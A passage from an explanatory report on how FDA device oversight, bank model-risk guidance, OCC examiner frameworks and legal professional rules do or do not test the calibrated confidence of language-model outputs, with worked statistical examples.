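Testing the elements one at a time could miss failures that occur only in combination. For example, calibration errors in different groups of patients can cancel out in the overall average, so the company would have to measure calibration for each group, and preferably again after paraphrasing the questions.

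The test would cover the finished device as users will see it, not the language model alone. This is the right choice for stated confidence, which can change a lot with the prompt. The FDA also recognizes that public test sets can leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients.

### Who grades the answers?

Companies would fix the scoring rules, expert graders and passing criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could be a grader if it met the same condition.

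This kind of independence prevents a conflict of interest, but a device can still look better calibrated than it is if the language model grading it makes the same mistakes. People would therefore still have to check a sample of the model's grades.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorized and has argued for such graders since 2024, proposed auditing them against acceptance rates above 95%. That threshold would be too low for a grader working alone. Suppose a device gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the grader misjudges 5% of right and wrong answers alike. The grader flags 49 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so the error rate appears to be 6.8% instead of 2%. It is still useful as a filter, because experts who review the 68 flagged answers will find 19 of the 20 errors. They will find fewer if the grader makes the same mistakes as the device.

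### Does it work in a clinic?

The FDA would also want evidence from real or realistic care, which it calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches, from the least to the most rigorous:

1. The company runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device goes through a silent trial in a live clinic, like the one in the drug-interaction plan.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
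5. The company runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. Matching the median clinician can be a fairly low standard, as in the heart-risk test, and it doesn't test the device's confidence.

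The FDA asks for advice on how many cases these studies should include. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) raises a more basic gap. A company normally bases its criteria for passing on the device's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For stated confidence, at least, the requirement is easy to write, for example "at most 1% of answers marked 95% or higher are wrong".

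### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most disputed idea, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift in performance.

Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted and continues after the device changes. It adds that early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. These are good arguments for monitoring, but weaker arguments for skipping a calibration test.

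Suppose a company believes that 1% of its device's confident answers are wrong, but the true figure is 5%. Hospitals rely on 1,000 of these answers a day. The earlier monitoring plan would have about an 85% chance of detecting the problem within four weeks, but in that time hospitals would have relied on 1,400 wrong answers out of 28,000, which is 1,120 more than the company expected. The device would almost certainly have failed a test before sale that required 299 confident answers to all be correct, and such a test would cost far less than a clinical trial.

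The trade makes more sense for faults that testing before sale can't find, such as those caused by a later guideline or a new group of patients. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far with it, because the agency has suggested similar trades for other devices but been reluctant to make them. According to MedTech Dive, a digital health pilot called TEMPO already goes further by letting companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant offers therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

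Monitoring also depends on knowing when the underlying model has changed. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would describe the model and commit to giving notice of updates. This would address the problem faced by Ceylan and colleagues, who could not verify that ChatGPT-5 had stayed the same for two weeks. However, the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this.

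Formal rules could be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance only years later. Companies can still get devices authorized under existing rules. In December 2025, for example, the FDA cleared a language-model function from UpDoc that does a narrow task under a clinician's supervision.

### What the commenters want

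The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of the grid but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, companies could describe similar devices differently, or design a device to stay just inside a lower category.

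The Chamber also objects to testing a device for general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks that show where the device is reliable and what uncertainties remain. The evidence on abstention supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst of five models on altered exam questions and best on unsafe requests, a difference that a single competency grade would have hidden. A task-specific test could easily include stated confidence, though the Chamber does not ask for this.

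The Chamber also makes a more doubtful request, that the harm axis take account of any qualified person who reviews an output before anyone acts on it. Review reduces risk, but physicians trained to use AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. A company that relies on this review to claim lower risk should have to show how many of the device's errors reviewers catch, especially errors in its confident answers.

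Healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The maker is best equipped to run a general test, because it controls the model and the prompt. But calibration can change from one site to another, and only the hospital has its own patients' records, so a local test would still be needed even if the company were liable.

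Before the FDA released its paper, the American Medical Association had called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation (AMA). In an earlier disagreement over whether the FDA needs new methods, the device industry group AdvaMed argued in January 2025 that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

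AdvaMed has also opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices, preferring existing quality rules and a risk-based approach (Healthcare Dive). If the FDA accepted less evidence before sale without making monitoring compulsory, companies would benefit, but patients might go without the monitoring meant to compensate for the reduced evidence.

### Finance: the right test, for other models

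Bank regulators already describe a test that would work well for stated confidence, but they exclude language models from it. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

The guidance concerns complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a statistical model of loan defaults. Sound practice under it has three main parts:

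- Before first use, the bank checks the model's design, assumptions and data.
- In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened.
- It keeps monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change.

Outcomes analysis can test the calibration of a model that gives probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank expects about 20 defaults, but 35 occur. If the 2% estimates were correct and defaults were independent, there would be 35 or more defaults less than 1% of the time. The bank would then consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The regulators don't set a permitted gap between predicted and actual outcomes, so each bank chooses its own.

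They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. They say banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Secrecy does little to stop a bank from testing a model's stated confidence, because the test requires only the confidence scores and the outcomes.

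A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, but a weaker one for leaving these models out of guidance that consists mostly of general principles. The exclusion makes more sense for a model that drafts memos than for one that states a probability of default, because the probability can be compared with an outcome and a memo can't.

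If a conventional credit model and a language model both give a borrower a 2% chance of default, the guidance recommends outcomes analysis only for the conventional one. The guidance may still apply indirectly when a language model reads applicants' documents and passes their income to a conventional credit model, because the bank should assess the quality of that input. For language models themselves, the regulators say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

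SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than \$30 billion in assets.

### What bank examiners may look at

The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers "Super Intelligence", which the OCC, following an executive order, uses to mean the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise" and "potential". The term therefore includes a chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts and is not limited to AI that surpasses people.

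The framework has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, performance monitoring and vendor risk. Examiners may judge a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC notes that a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

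This gives examiners a reason to ask about stated confidence when a bank relies on it. Suppose a bank sends loan applications to an employee only if the model's stated confidence is below 95%. The threshold is then one of the bank's controls, and the framework calls for evidence that controls keep working. An examiner could reasonably ask how often the model is wrong about applications above the threshold.

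But examiners don't have to ask, because the OCC calls its considerations illustrative and leaves much to their judgment. It also tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. That makes sense for how a bank is organized, since a bad loan is a credit loss whichever model approved it, but it could mean that nobody at the bank is specifically responsible for checking the model's confidence.

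### Law: the lawyer answers for the output

Lawyers already have binding duties when they use AI, but these cover the lawyer's conduct, not the model's performance. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association said that competence includes a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but states base their binding rules of professional conduct on the association's model rules.

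Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts does not have to read all of them if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. This tests the tool's accuracy, not its stated confidence, and the opinion gives no sample size. If a lawyer reads 20 contracts and finds no errors, the tool could still be wrong on up to about 14% of contracts (at 95% assurance).

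The duty is stricter for court filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Kansas court in *Lexos* found that five attorneys had breached this duty. A model's stated confidence offers lawyers little protection, since few judges would accept relying on it, even at 98%, as a reasonable inquiry.

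Some judges have added their own orders. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked the AI's text against reliable sources. The federal appeals court for the same region considered a similar rule but rejected it in 2024, leaving lawyers' ordinary duties in place. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows staff or judges to use generative AI to have a policy that includes reasonable steps to verify the output.

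An order to check everything applies however confident the model is. That is reasonable for confirming that a case exists, which takes almost no effort. But it also means a better-calibrated model saves no work on a filing, so legal software companies have less reason to improve calibration. They have more reason to improve it for contract review, where the professional rules allow a tested tool to replace some of the reading.

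### Machine output as evidence

A different problem arises when someone offers a model's answer as evidence. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case from 2024, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The judge entered a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court and got the reply that experts should verify them. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that his court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

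Federal courts have no special rule for machine output yet. A committee of the federal judiciary published a draft, Rule 707, in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the Rule 702 standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods that fit the facts of the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

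Courts that apply Rule 702 may consider a method's known error rate, which could raise the question of calibration. Suppose a program with an overall error rate of 8% gives a 97% probability that two recordings have the same speaker. To judge how far a jury should trust the 97%, the court would need to know how often the program is right when it gives a probability of about 97% on recordings of similar quality, which the overall error rate does not show. Nothing in the draft specifically requires evidence of accuracy at that confidence level, but the opposing lawyer could ask for it.

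The draft would not cover briefs, because a brief is argument and not evidence. A judge could therefore exclude a model's untested probability from a trial but still read a brief that a lawyer wrote with the same model.

### Does anyone require calibrated confidence?

| Source | Who would have to show something | Does it bind? | What it means for stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA discussion paper | The device company | No | Calibration is one of ten possible elements, with no limit set |
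| SR 26-2 | The bank | No, and it excludes language models | Outcomes analysis would test it if they were included |
| OCC framework | The bank, if an examiner asks | No, its considerations are illustrative | An examiner could ask whether a confidence threshold works |
| Lawyers' duties and court rules | The lawyer | Yes | None, since the lawyer must check whatever the model's confidence |
| Draft Rule 707 | The party offering the output | Not in force | Could come up as a question about error rates |

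In medicine and finance, the documents that come closest to a test of the model's confidence are not binding. In law, the binding duties make the lawyer responsible and do not address the model's confidence. This protects clients only if lawyers check the model's output, and the court decisions on fake citations show that some do not.

A regulator could have a good reason not to require a low ECE, since a company could meet that requirement by attaching the same confidence to every answer, like the earlier model that stated 74% each time. A limit on the error rate among confident answers would be harder to game, provided the company also had to report how many answers were confident. Otherwise it could pass by marking only its easiest answers as confident.
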